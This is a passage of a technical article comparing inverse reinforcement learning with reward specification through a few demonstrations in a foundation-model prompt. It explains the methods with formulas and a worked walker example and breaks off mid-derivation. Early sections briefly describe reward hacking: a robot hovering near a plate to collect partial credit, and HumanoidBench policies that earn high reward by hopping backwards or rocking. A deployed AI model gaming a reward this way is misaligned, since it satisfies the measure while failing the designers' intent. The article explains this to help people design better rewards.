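# Specifying rewards with a few demonstrations in a prompt, compared with inverse reinforcement learning

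## Rewards, demonstrations and what counts as a sample

In reinforcement learning (RL), a machine called the agent learns to act by trial and error. What it learns depends on its reward function, a rule that scores how desirable a state, an action or a whole episode is. Engineers usually write this rule by hand, but they can also derive it from demonstrations, which are trajectories, videos or texts that an expert produces as examples of the behaviour they want. The established method for this, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), dates from around 2000 and fits a reward function to recorded behaviour. In a newer method, a person puts a few examples in the prompt of a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data. The model then assesses new behaviour or writes a rule for assessing it. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) say in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* that IRL needs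 tens to hundreds of recorded expert episodes, while their own prompt-based method needs three to ten. Whether their method needs fewer resources overall depends on what else each method uses.

### A robot, a bowl and a plate

RL treats a task, such as a household robot putting a bowl on a plate, as a Markov decision process with five parts, $(S, A, p, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states, each describing where the bowl and plate are, how the arm is bent, and whether the gripper is open. $A$ is the set of actions, here motor commands. The transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, which allows for accidents such as the bowl slipping. The process is "Markov" because this chance depends only on the present state and action. The reward function $R(s, a)$ gives the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the discount factor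 $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones.

A policy, $\pi$, is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions. One episode under a policy yields a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and the discounted rewards along it add up to the return. RL looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

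where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the length of the episode. Suppose the reward is 1 at the step where the bowl comes to rest on the plate with the gripper open, after which the episode ends, and 0 at every other step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that succeeds at step 10 has a return of $0.9^{10}$, about 0.35. One that takes until step 20 has about 0.12. The faster policy wins, although the reward function contains nothing about speed.

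*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the learning as a loop in which the robot observes the state, acts, receives a reward, observes the next state and uses the record to adjust its policy. Nobody tells the robot which action is right. A robot that starts with random movements may go a very long time without a single reward of 1, so designers often add partial credit. For exactly this task, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a hand-written reward that combines the success condition with a term for the distance to the target. Partial credit speeds up learning, but it can also lead to reward hacking, where the robot gets a high measured reward without doing what the designer wanted. For example, if every step near the plate adds reward, the robot may collect more by hovering there with the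 bowl in its gripper than by letting go.

### Why people infer rewards instead of writing them

In practice, designers arrive at a reward by trial and error. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), researchers wrote to groups that had published driving systems, and eight described how they had designed their rewards. All eight had started with a weighted sum of features, then changed the weights or the features until the agent learned to drive acceptably.

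Even a reward that experts have refined for a public benchmark can favour unintended behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines the walking and crawling tasks in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid exercises. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward. The only two raters, both co-authors, judged all nine unnatural. The paper also includes two hand-written policies that reached comparable scores by hopping backwards or rocking in place, so the fault lies in the reward and not in a quirk of training. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a related problem, in which a reward works in the training scenarios the designer had in mind but leads to unintended behaviour when the agent meets a new kind of terrain.

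Some tasks are also easier to do than to define. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example, because drivers balance many aims and few could write down how much weight they give each one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) adds acrobatic robot movements and qualities of text such as helpfulness. A demonstration also shows how to do the task, which a success condition alone leaves out. However, Gammelli and colleagues advise against demonstrations where the expert is inconsistent or where a good simulator makes trial and error easy.

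### Two routes from demonstrations to a reward

IRL reverses RL by starting from behaviour and looking for a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal or at least likely. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) wanted to use it both to build skilled agents and to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. They regarded the reward function as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). In the bowl example, a person would guide the arm through the job many times, and IRL would search for numbers that make those movements look like good choices. Many different reward functions fit the same recordings, so every IRL method needs some further principle for choosing among them. Some versions of IRL need only a few demonstrations of the task at hand. *Generalize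 and Guide* (2026) reviews these "few-shot" versions, most of which first train on a range of related tasks and then adapt to a new one.

In-context reward specification involves no fitting. The user puts the examples in a prompt, and a foundation model, whose weights stay fixed, supplies the reward or the rule for computing it. An ordinary RL algorithm then trains a policy on that reward, as it would after IRL. Many roboticists use foundation models to help assess robot behaviour. The survey by Liang and colleagues covers 114 such methods, though many of them train the model further on robot data rather than relying on a prompt alone.

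### Examples in a prompt

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces a likely continuation. For example, the first line of a prompt might describe a bowl lying beside a plate and end with the word "failed". In the second line, the bowl is on the plate, the gripper is open, and the verdict is "succeeded". In the third, the bowl is on the plate but the gripper still holds it, and the verdict is "failed" again. A fourth line describes a new scene and stops before the verdict. A capable model will usually complete it with a verdict that fits the pattern. This is called in-context learning, because the model uses examples in its prompt to handle a new case. Its weights don't change, so the examples have no effect once they are removed from the prompt.

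Three lines can be enough here because the model already knows something about bowls, grippers and success from its pretraining, whereas a classifier trained from scratch would need far more data. Large language models are pretrained on several terabytes of text, according to *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). A vision-language model (VLM) also accepts images, so its examples can be video frames.

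Researchers have used examples in prompts to specify rewards in three distinct ways.

A language model can judge an agent's behaviour with the help of labelled examples, each of which pairs a piece of good or bad behaviour with a verdict on it. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) build a prompt from four pieces of text: a description of the task, the user's examples, an account of the episode the agent has just finished, and a question about whether that episode meets the user's objective. A small program converts the model's answer into a reward of 1 or 0. The user doesn't have to be good at the task, since someone who negotiates badly can still label negotiations as good or bad.

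Demonstrations can instead serve as a standard against which the model compares new behaviour. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) give a VLM the shuffled frames of a demonstration video, each labelled with how much of the task is complete, followed by the shuffled frames of a new video. The model then estimates the percentage complete for each new frame. The demonstration labels require no human judgement, because frame $t$ of a demonstration with $T$ frames counts as $t/T$ complete. This assumes that progress increases with time, which is reasonable for a smooth success but wrong if the expert drops the bowl halfway and starts again.

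The remaining approach uses the demonstrations before training starts. Gumbsch and colleagues give one VLM demonstrations and cases that the current instruction got wrong, and have it propose a better instruction for the VLM that will judge the robot. They then freeze the best instruction and use it without the demonstrations. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the reward as a Python function and revise it until it separates expert states from others. The finished function runs without the language model. A person can also read the instruction or the code and object to it, which is harder with numbers output directly by a neural network.

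### Judging behaviour and copying it

Demonstrations can also teach actions directly, without a reward. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state by maximising the average of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the recorded state-action pairs. In-context imitation puts the demonstrations in a model's prompt, and the model outputs the next action. According to Ma and colleagues, most earlier work on in-context learning in robotics took this second approach.

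Copying is simple and needs no trial and error, but a cloned policy drifts away from what the expert showed. A small mistake takes it to a state slightly unlike any in the recordings, where it makes a larger mistake and drifts further. One remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, in which the robot acts and the expert then gives the right action for each state the robot reached, which means more work for the expert.

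A reward can cover situations that the expert never met. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must cross a city quickly. Cloning teaches it to turn right at a particular junction, whereas IRL may teach it to prefer roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which still helps at junctions the expert never visited. However, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that demonstrations in a single environment only partly determine the reward, so it carries over only to environments with sufficiently related dynamics. Someone also still has to train a policy on the reward, and a method that needs fewer demonstrations may use a lot of resources in that training.

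### Six costs under one name

Sample efficiency means how little data a method needs to reach a given quality. The term is useful only when we specify which data we are counting, and for the methods here, six kinds could count.

| Cost | One unit | In the bowl task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert trajectories | One demonstration | A person guides the arm through the job once |
| Human labels | One verdict | A person marks a step or an episode as success or failure |
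| Failed or random trajectories | One episode without expert behaviour | The arm moves at random and knocks the bowl over |
| Environment steps | One action and its result | The robot moves its arm slightly during training |
| Model calls | One prompt and its answer | The VLM assesses one video |
| Pretraining data | Text, images or video | Everything the VLM learned from beforehand |

Every comparison in the later sections names which of these it counts, since a method can need few samples of one kind and many of another. Ho and Ermon introduced GAIL in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). The method descends from IRL and trains a policy against a classifier that separates expert behaviour from the agent's own. They called it "quite sample efficient in terms of expert data" but conceded that it was not so in terms of environment interaction. For simulated robots, *Independent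 Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (2019) cites as few as 200 expert transitions (single steps) and up to 25 million steps by the learner. GAIL needs so many steps partly because it typically discards its trajectories after one update and has to collect new ones, as *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* (2025) explains. Later variants that reuse old data need far fewer steps.

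Taking 25 million steps may be tolerable in a simulator, but a real arm that takes ten actions a second would need about 29 days without a pause. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that real attempts also use up equipment and energy, and often need a person to supervise and reset the scene.

Even figures within a single row can be hard to compare because their units differ. The 200 in the GAIL figure are individual steps, whereas Sapora and colleagues give GAIL up to 200 whole trajectories in their comparison. Their own method's requirements are also measured in different units. For each task in BabyAI, a set of maze-like puzzles, it receives eight expert and eight negative trajectories. For each of four simulated robots, it needs about 2,000 model calls to arrive at a reward, plus environment steps to train a policy on that reward. Gumbsch and colleagues need only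 a few demonstrations, but a human expert labels every step in them as success or not. This may take less work than it sounds, since marking the moment of success in a video determines the label for every earlier step.

Methods also differ in when they call the model. A model that gives verdicts during training must be called repeatedly. Gumbsch and colleagues reduce the number of calls by requesting a reward only at the end of each episode, which gives the robot sparser feedback. If the model writes reward code instead, all the calls come before training.

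Pretraining is the hardest item to account for. A user who wants a bowl placed on a plate can reasonably leave it out, because the same model serves many other tasks and this task's share of the pretraining is tiny. But pretraining may be the most important row in the table for explaining why three examples can be enough. Few-shot IRL raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because it trains on related tasks before it receives its handful of demonstrations.

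## How inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward

IRL infers the reward without a pretrained model, using only the recordings, a description of the states, and an assumption about how the expert chooses actions. The earliest methods assumed that the expert acts optimally. A model from 2008 assumes only that the expert is more likely to choose better behaviour, and the neural-network methods of 2016 and 2017 build on it.

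A small example shows how much the recovered reward depends on the assumption. Someone walks to a bus stop by one of two routes. Route A takes four steps and avoids the grass, while route B takes two steps and crosses the grass once. Each step has a reward of $-1$ and crossing the grass adds $-c$, where $c$ is unknown, so the undiscounted return is $-4$ for A and $-2-c$ for B. IRL has to infer $c$ from the routes the walker takes.

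### Rewards that make the expert optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts with the easiest case, where there are finitely many states and the learner knows both the transition probabilities and the expert's whole policy. Number the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is $a_1$. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and let $R$ list the reward of each state. The value of a state under the expert's policy is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, which rearranges to $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$. As The Gradient sets out, the expert's policy is optimal exactly when every other action $a$ satisfies

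$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

Each row of this condition concerns one state, and holds if the expert's action there leads, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that action $a$ leads to. All the conditions are linear in $R$, so linear programming can search the rewards that satisfy them.

For a walker who always takes A, the condition simplifies to $-4 \geq -2-c$, or $c \geq 2$, so penalties of 2 and 200 both fit. If the step cost is also unknown, a reward of zero everywhere fits too, since it makes every policy optimal. The lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024) list this as the basic problem with the method.

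Ng and Russell therefore added two preferences. The reward should make the expert's action beat the next-best action by as much as possible, subject to a cap on the reward's size, and it should be zero in most states. For the second, they subtract $\lambda$ times the total size of the rewards. In the walker's case, the trips establish only that $c$ is at least 2, and the program maximises $(c-2) - \lambda c$. It sets $c$ to the designer's cap if $\lambda$ is below 1, and to 2 if $\lambda$ is above 1.

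Assuming strict optimality also works poorly when the expert is inconsistent. Suppose the walker takes A on nine trips out of ten and B on the tenth. Both routes can be optimal only if $c$ is exactly 2, but then the walker would have no reason to prefer A.

Ng and Russell's third algorithm handles the more realistic case in which the expert's policy is known only through recorded trajectories. It represents the reward as a weighted sum of features and compares the expert's estimated return with the returns of some candidate policies. A linear program finds the weights for which the expert's return exceeds the candidates' by the most. RL then finds the best policy for those weights, and that policy joins the candidates for the next round. Parr considers the algorithm inefficient but an important first step. Most later methods also alternate between adjusting the reward and finding a policy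 for it.

### Matching the expert's features

Four years later, Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can do as well as the expert without finding the expert's reward. They describe each state by $k$ features $\phi(s)$, such as whether a car has just collided or is in the middle lane, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum $w^* \cdot \phi(s)$. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals it collects on average:

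$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right].$$

The expected return of the policy is then $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, its return is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's for every weight vector of length at most 1. The learner therefore doesn't need to identify which of these vectors is the true one.

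The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is $\epsilon$ or less.
4. Otherwise, run RL with those weights, add the resulting policy to the collection and return to step 2.

At the end, the designer can inspect the collected policies and choose one, or the program can mix several by drawing one at random at the start of each episode.

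The walker who takes A nine times in ten averages 3.8 steps and 0.1 grass crossings per trip. Suppose the algorithm has to learn the weight on steps too, and starts from route B, with two steps and one crossing. The weights that best separate the walker's averages from B's are in the ratio $+2$ per step to $-1$ per crossing. RL with these weights returns route A. The walker's averages lie on the line between A and B, so no weights give the walker a higher reward than both routes, and the algorithm stops. Taking A on 90% of trips and B on 10% matches the walker's averages exactly.

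But those weights reward the walker for every extra step. This does no harm when there are two fixed routes, but in an open field a machine trained on the same weights would wander indefinitely. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm doesn't necessarily recover the underlying reward. It mainly produces a policy, and nobody should expect to reuse the weights, which are a by-product, elsewhere.

The guarantee also depends on the features. If they can't express the true reward exactly, the learner may fall short of the expert by an amount proportional to the largest error in approximating that reward. Somebody has to choose the features by hand, and the number of demonstrations doesn't account for this prior knowledge.

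### A probability for every trajectory

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) addressed both the ambiguity and the inconsistent expert in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many distributions over trajectories match the expert's average feature counts. They choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one, because it adds no preference that the counts don't call for. Where actions have certain results, the probability of a trajectory $\zeta$ with feature counts $f_\zeta$ is then

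$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)} \exp\left(\theta^{\top} f_\zeta\right),$$

where $\theta$ holds the reward weights and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory $e$ times as likely, about 2.7.

Fitting the model means choosing the weights that maximise the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, $\sum_i \log P(\tilde{\zeta}_i \mid \theta)$. Divided by the number of demonstrations, its gradient is

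$$\tilde{f} - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid \theta) f_\zeta,$$

the expert's average feature counts minus the counts that the current model predicts. If the expert meets a feature more often than the model predicts, its weight goes up, and if less often, its weight goes down. The log-likelihood is concave in this deterministic case, so climbing the gradient can't end at a merely local peak.

For the walker, the model gives

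$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-2-c}} = e^{c-2}.$$

The expert takes A nine times for every trip along B, so $e^{c-2} = 9$ and $c = 2 + \ln 9$, about 4.2. Gradient ascent reaches the same value. With a penalty of 2, the model predicts a grass crossing on half of all trips, but the expert crosses on a tenth, so gradient ascent raises the penalty. With a penalty of 5, the model predicts crossings on just under 5% of trips, so gradient ascent lowers it.

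The table shows how likely each penalty makes two different records of trips.

| Grass penalty $c$ | Chance of taking A | Likelihood of nine A trips and one B trip | Likelihood of three A trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.0010 | 0.125 |
| 4.2 | 0.900 | 0.0387 | 0.729 |
| 6 | 0.982 | 0.0153 | 0.947 |
| 10 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.999 |

With ten trips, the likelihood peaks at a penalty of 4.2. With only three trips, all along A, it keeps rising towards 1 as the penalty grows, so no finite penalty is best. The gradient always points towards a larger penalty because the expert never crossed the grass in those three trips, while the model always predicts some crossings.

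A finite answer then has to come from outside the demonstrations. One remedy is regularisation, here subtracting $\lambda c$ from the log-likelihood to discourage large penalties. For the three trips, $\lambda = 0.3$ gives a penalty of 4.2 and $\lambda = 0.03$ gives 6.6. The data are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the designer's choice of $\lambda$. Ziebart and colleagues used a training method with a similar effect, which they justify by the uncertainty in averages from a limited sample. The other remedy is a prior. Ramachandran and Amir showed in 2007 how to combine prior knowledge with the expert's actions into a probability distribution over reward functions. Someone who already thinks avoiding a lawn is worth a detour of a few steps would get a sensible estimate from three trips.

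Even the figure of 4.2 combines how much the walker dislikes grass with how consistently the walker acts on that dislike. A walker who takes A on 99 trips out of 100 gets an estimated penalty of 6.6, but may dislike grass no more than the first walker and just be less absent-minded. The estimate is still more useful than a matched policy in one respect, because a machine that maximises this reward will always take A, whereas one that matches the expert's features also copies the expert's lapses.

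Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on 12 weeks of recorded driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Each of the road network's more than 300,000 segments was a state, and 22 features described the types of road and turn. After training on about 1,850 trips, the model predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their start and destination. The predicted route matched at least 90% of the distance driven on 53.0% of these trips. An earlier IRL method based on margins reached 46.6%. A model that applies the exponential rule to each action separately, as Ramachandran and Amir's does, reached 50.8% at best. Applying the rule action by action favours routes with few junctions, because every fork splits the probability again.

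The simplest baseline, which assumed that drivers take the fastest route, scored 43.1% without any demonstrations. Learning from nearly 2,000 recorded trips therefore added about ten percentage points to that score.

### Training against a classifier

Computing the model's predicted feature counts was manageable in Pittsburgh because the researchers had a map. Their algorithm works backwards from the possible end points to find the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to find how often the driver visits each road. There is no such map for a simulated humanoid, and its states are continuous.

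*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* gets round this by dropping the explicit reward. Ho and Ermon first proved that running maximum-entropy IRL without any limit on the reward, and then RL on the result, produces a policy that visits each state-action pair as often as the expert does. If the aim is imitation, the learner can pursue that match directly. GAIL's classifier $D$, called the discriminator, estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner. Its training maximises

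$$J(\pi, D) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \pi_E}\left[\log\left(1 - D(s,a)\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \pi}\left[\log D(s,a)\right],$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $\pi$ the learner's. The learner's training minimises $J(\pi, D)$ minus $\lambda$ times the entropy of $\pi$, which favours policies that keep their options open. In each round the learner collects new trajectories, the discriminator takes a training step, and the policy takes a step that lowers its average cost $\log D(s,a)$.

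Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using experts they had trained by RL on the true reward. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, whichever number of demonstrations they tried. On the humanoid task it equalled the expert, while behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Two methods that match hand-chosen features did worse than random actions on a four-legged robot called Ant. On a reaching task, however, behavioural cloning needed less expert data than GAIL.

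GAIL mainly returns a policy. Once the learner matches the expert, the discriminator can do no better than guess, so it outputs 0.5 for every state and action. A constant score is useless for training another agent, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, AIRL, gives the discriminator a particular form from which a reward can be extracted:

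$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

In AIRL, $D$ is the probability that a step came from the expert, the reverse of GAIL's convention. The network learns $f$, while $\pi(a \mid s)$ in the formula comes from the current policy. The learner's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. At the end of training this discriminator also outputs 0.5 everywhere, which requires $\exp f$ to equal $\pi(a \mid s)$. So $f$ still contains information, because it has become the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities.

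For the walker, $f$ at the fork is $\ln 0.9$ for A and $\ln 0.1$ for B, a difference of 2.2. The rest of each route has only one path, so $f$ there is $\ln 1 = 0$. These numbers reproduce the walker's habits but don't give a separate value for walking on grass. If builders lengthen route A to eight steps, and the new steps also score 0, an agent trained on $f$ will still choose A. Under the reward recovered with maximum entropy, A would total $-8$ and B $-6.2$, so the agent would switch to B.

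To get a reward of that reusable kind, AIRL splits $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The function $g$ depends only on the state and is the reward to keep. The terms in $h$ absorb shaping, which is extra reward for moving towards promising states. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in the training environment but can mislead an agent once the dynamics change. Fu and colleagues proved that in deterministic environments, if the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics meet a further condition, $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant. The constant is harmless when all episodes have the same length, but it would matter for the walker, because A has twice as many steps as B.

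AIRL performed about as well as GAIL in tests where the environment stayed the same. When the dynamics changed, AIRL's state-only rewards still led to good or nearly optimal behaviour, while GAIL failed. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that even a different level of noise in the transitions can make a learned policy unusable.

Later researchers had mixed results with AIRL. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) review reports of poor transfer and attribute them to the RL algorithm used inside AIRL. They derive a condition for transfer, which is roughly that the expert's policy doesn't split the environment into parts that never connect, and argue that large environments almost always meet it. However, their main analysis draws the transition probabilities at random, so any state can lead to any other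 in one step, unlike the movement of a robot arm. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that uses only fresh data, because this is more stable, and then training the new policy with one that reuses old data.

### Why reward and policy take turns

The learner alternates between updating the reward and working out how an agent would behave under it because the maximum-entropy gradient depends on both the expert's behavior and the agent's. The expert's term comes from the recordings and never changes, but the agent's term changes whenever the reward does. A pocket calculator is enough to compute the agent's term for two routes, but for a robot, the learner has to train a policy on the current reward and observe what it does.

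| Method | Policy work for each reward update | Main product |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's trajectory algorithm | A full RL run | A reward |
| Feature matching | A full RL run | A set of policies |
| Maximum entropy, 2008 | Dynamic programming on a known map | A reward |
| GAIL | One policy step on new trajectories | A policy |
| AIRL | A policy update on new trajectories | A reward, plus a policy |

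The extra work requires environment steps unless the map is known, in which case it requires only computation. If a task takes a million steps to learn by RL and the reward needs 50 updates, a method that does a full RL run in each update uses 50 million steps. Feature matching can need many rounds, because Abbeel and Ng's upper limit on the number of rounds grows slightly faster than the number of features.

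GAIL and AIRL avoid most of this by improving the policy only a little between discriminator updates. But Ho and Ermon found that GAIL used about as many environment steps as training the expert by RL on the true reward, so the demonstrations replaced the reward function without reducing the trial and error. They suggested starting from a behaviourally cloned policy to speed up learning.

Alternating between reward and policy updates also makes training unstable. The policy is trained on a reward that changes whenever the policy improves, and small errors in either can build up. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, say that inner-loop optimisation, repeated dynamic programming and adversarial training make IRL hard to use with flexible models such as neural networks.

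### Cheaper and steadier training since 2025

Some methods drop the discriminator and return to maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) show in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* that several existing methods already do this, whether or not they were described that way. These methods alternate one round of policy improvement with one gradient step on the reward, so they don't need a full RL run for each reward update. Some need even less compute because they learn only the value of each action and derive the reward from it, but this mixes the reward with the environment's dynamics and makes it less reliable when the dynamics change.

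A gradient step that is too large can still make the fit to the expert worse. Earlier methods shrank the steps on a fixed schedule to deal with this. Chen and colleagues instead calculate a lower bound on the likelihood near the current reward and make only changes that raise the bound, so the likelihood can't fall. They describe this as the first formal guarantee of stability in IRL. The proof assumes that the learner computes the best policy exactly at every stage, which isn't possible on a robot. Their practical algorithm, PIRO, approximates the safe step size and adds a few reward updates to a standard RL algorithm that reuses old data. On simulated robots and recordings of animal behaviour, it matched or beat the leading alternatives and trained more steadily.

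Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to reduce environment steps in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*. They say IRL usually requires thousands of episodes, which is impractical on a physical robot. Their system, MPAIL2, learns a model of how the robot's actions change its camera images. Before each movement, it simulates many short plans in this model and scores them with the current reward. It also keeps all its past experience to train both the reward and the policy. It uses no pretraining, no hand-written reward and no record of the expert's motor commands.

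On a real arm, MPAIL2 learned to pick up and place an object with 82% success in under 40 minutes, including resets. Behavioural cloning reached 12%, and an RL method that had both a reward function and recorded actions reached 0% with the same amount of interaction. Removing the planner cut MPAIL2's success to 16%, and removing the learned model as well cut it to 0%, so these two components seem to be why it needs so little interaction.

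The 82% is the average for the best saved version from each of three training runs, which the researchers identified afterwards by testing. The last versions averaged 68%. The gap was wider on a simpler pushing task, where the best versions averaged 100% and the last ones 62%. Behavioural cloning scored 94% on that task, so it would have been the better choice for someone who couldn't test every saved version. Training had become much more efficient, but it still didn't reliably end with a good policy.

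### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

Maximum entropy tolerates occasional mistakes because it gives every trajectory some probability, but it treats a consistent bad habit as a preference. If laziness leads the walker to cut across the grass on nine trips out of ten, the same formula gives $c = 2 - \ln 9$, about $-0.2$, which would mean that the walker slightly enjoys the grass. Some later versions estimate how skilled or noisy each demonstrator is. Others learn from demonstrations ranked from worse to better, and can sometimes outperform the best of them. But a ranking helps little when two demonstrators are equally good at different parts of a task.

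The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) takes as input an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible. It finds all the rewards consistent with each demonstrator's limit, then keeps only those consistent with every limit. The conditions are linear, as in Ng and Russell's original formulation.

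Suppose one walker always takes A, and someone vouches that this is at most 1 unit worse than the best route. The penalty must then be at least 1. A second, careless walker always takes B, which is at most 3 units worse than the best route. The penalty can then be at most 5, because a higher one would make B more than 3 units worse than A. The second walker's choice therefore sets an upper limit on the penalty, which the three flawless trips along A could not do.

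Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of surviving rewards. They also prove that the set can shrink toward the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator comes near that policy, as long as the demonstrators vary enough that every seriously wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's limit. They construct cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error no matter how good the data are by the new method's standard. Their method outperformed these baselines in gridworlds and in fine-tuning language models.

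Uninformative rewards, such as one that gives the same number for every state and action, can pass all the tests, so the method needs another rule for choosing among the rewards that pass. It also places a new demand on people, who must declare the limits. Each limit is in effect a human label on a whole demonstrator, and setting it requires some idea of how good the best behaviour would be. A limit that is too strict can rule out the true reward, while one that is too generous rules out very little.

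## How many demonstrations theory asks for, and what a prior saves

Theorists have worked out how many demonstrations are enough for a learner to match the expert's return. But the learner can't identify the expert's reward from any number of demonstrations in a single environment unless it starts with some idea of which rewards are likely.

### Rewards that demonstrations can't rule out

Suppose the learner in the bus-stop example knows neither the penalty for each step, $d$, nor the penalty for crossing the grass, $c$. Route A has a return of $-4d$ and route B has a return of $-2d-c$. If the walker always takes A and the learner assumes this is optimal, it can conclude only that $c \geq 2d$, which holds even if both penalties are zero.

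If the walker takes A on nine trips out of ten, maximum-entropy IRL excludes the zero reward, because that ratio requires $c - 2d = \ln 9$, or about 2.2. But many pairs of penalty and step cost meet this requirement, including 4.2 and 1, 2.2 and 0, and 12.2 and 5. Watching another million trips would give a more precise value for $c - 2d$ but would not distinguish between these pairs.

A learner can try to describe all the rewards that fit instead of picking one. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) study this feasible reward set, which contains every reward function with values between $-1$ and 1 that makes the expert's policy optimal. Ng and Russell had already described such a set with linear conditions, then used added preferences to pick one member.

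Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, use a formula that generates every member of the set:

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') - \zeta(s,a).$$

Here $V$ can be any function of the state, and its two terms are a form of shaping. The penalty $\zeta$ is zero for actions the expert takes and zero or more for the others. The resulting rewards must also stay within the permitted range. In a problem with 100 states and four actions, a reward function is a table of 400 numbers. If the expert uses one action in each state, the formula has 100 free values of $V$ and 300 free penalties, also 400 in total. So even complete knowledge of the expert's policy only rules out negative penalties and doesn't determine any of the 400 rewards.

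Weaker experts can help, as in Kim and colleagues' method. Poiani and colleagues had earlier used them alongside an optimal expert, also with a known limit on how far each one falls short. Each weaker expert caps the penalties for actions that this expert takes and the optimal one never does. The caps can shrink the set considerably if the weaker expert behaves differently from the optimal one but performs almost as well. They don't restrict $V$, however, so the ambiguity due to shaping remains.

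### Enough demonstrations to match the expert

Abbeel and Ng's feature matching avoids the ambiguity and needs demonstrations only to estimate the expert's feature totals. If each feature lies between 0 and 1, its discounted total lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that an average is far from its true value. For one feature, the chance that the average over $m$ trajectories is off by more than $\tau$ is at most $2\exp(-2m\tau^2(1-\gamma)^2)$. With $k$ features, the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most $k$ times this bound.

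Abbeel and Ng allow the learner's return to fall short of the expert's by $\epsilon$. Half of this covers the gap at which their algorithm stops, and half covers errors in the estimated totals. To keep the combined error of $k$ features below $\epsilon/2$, it is enough to keep each one below $\epsilon/(2\sqrt{k})$. Substituting this for $\tau$ and limiting the chance of failure to $\delta$ gives the number in their theorem:

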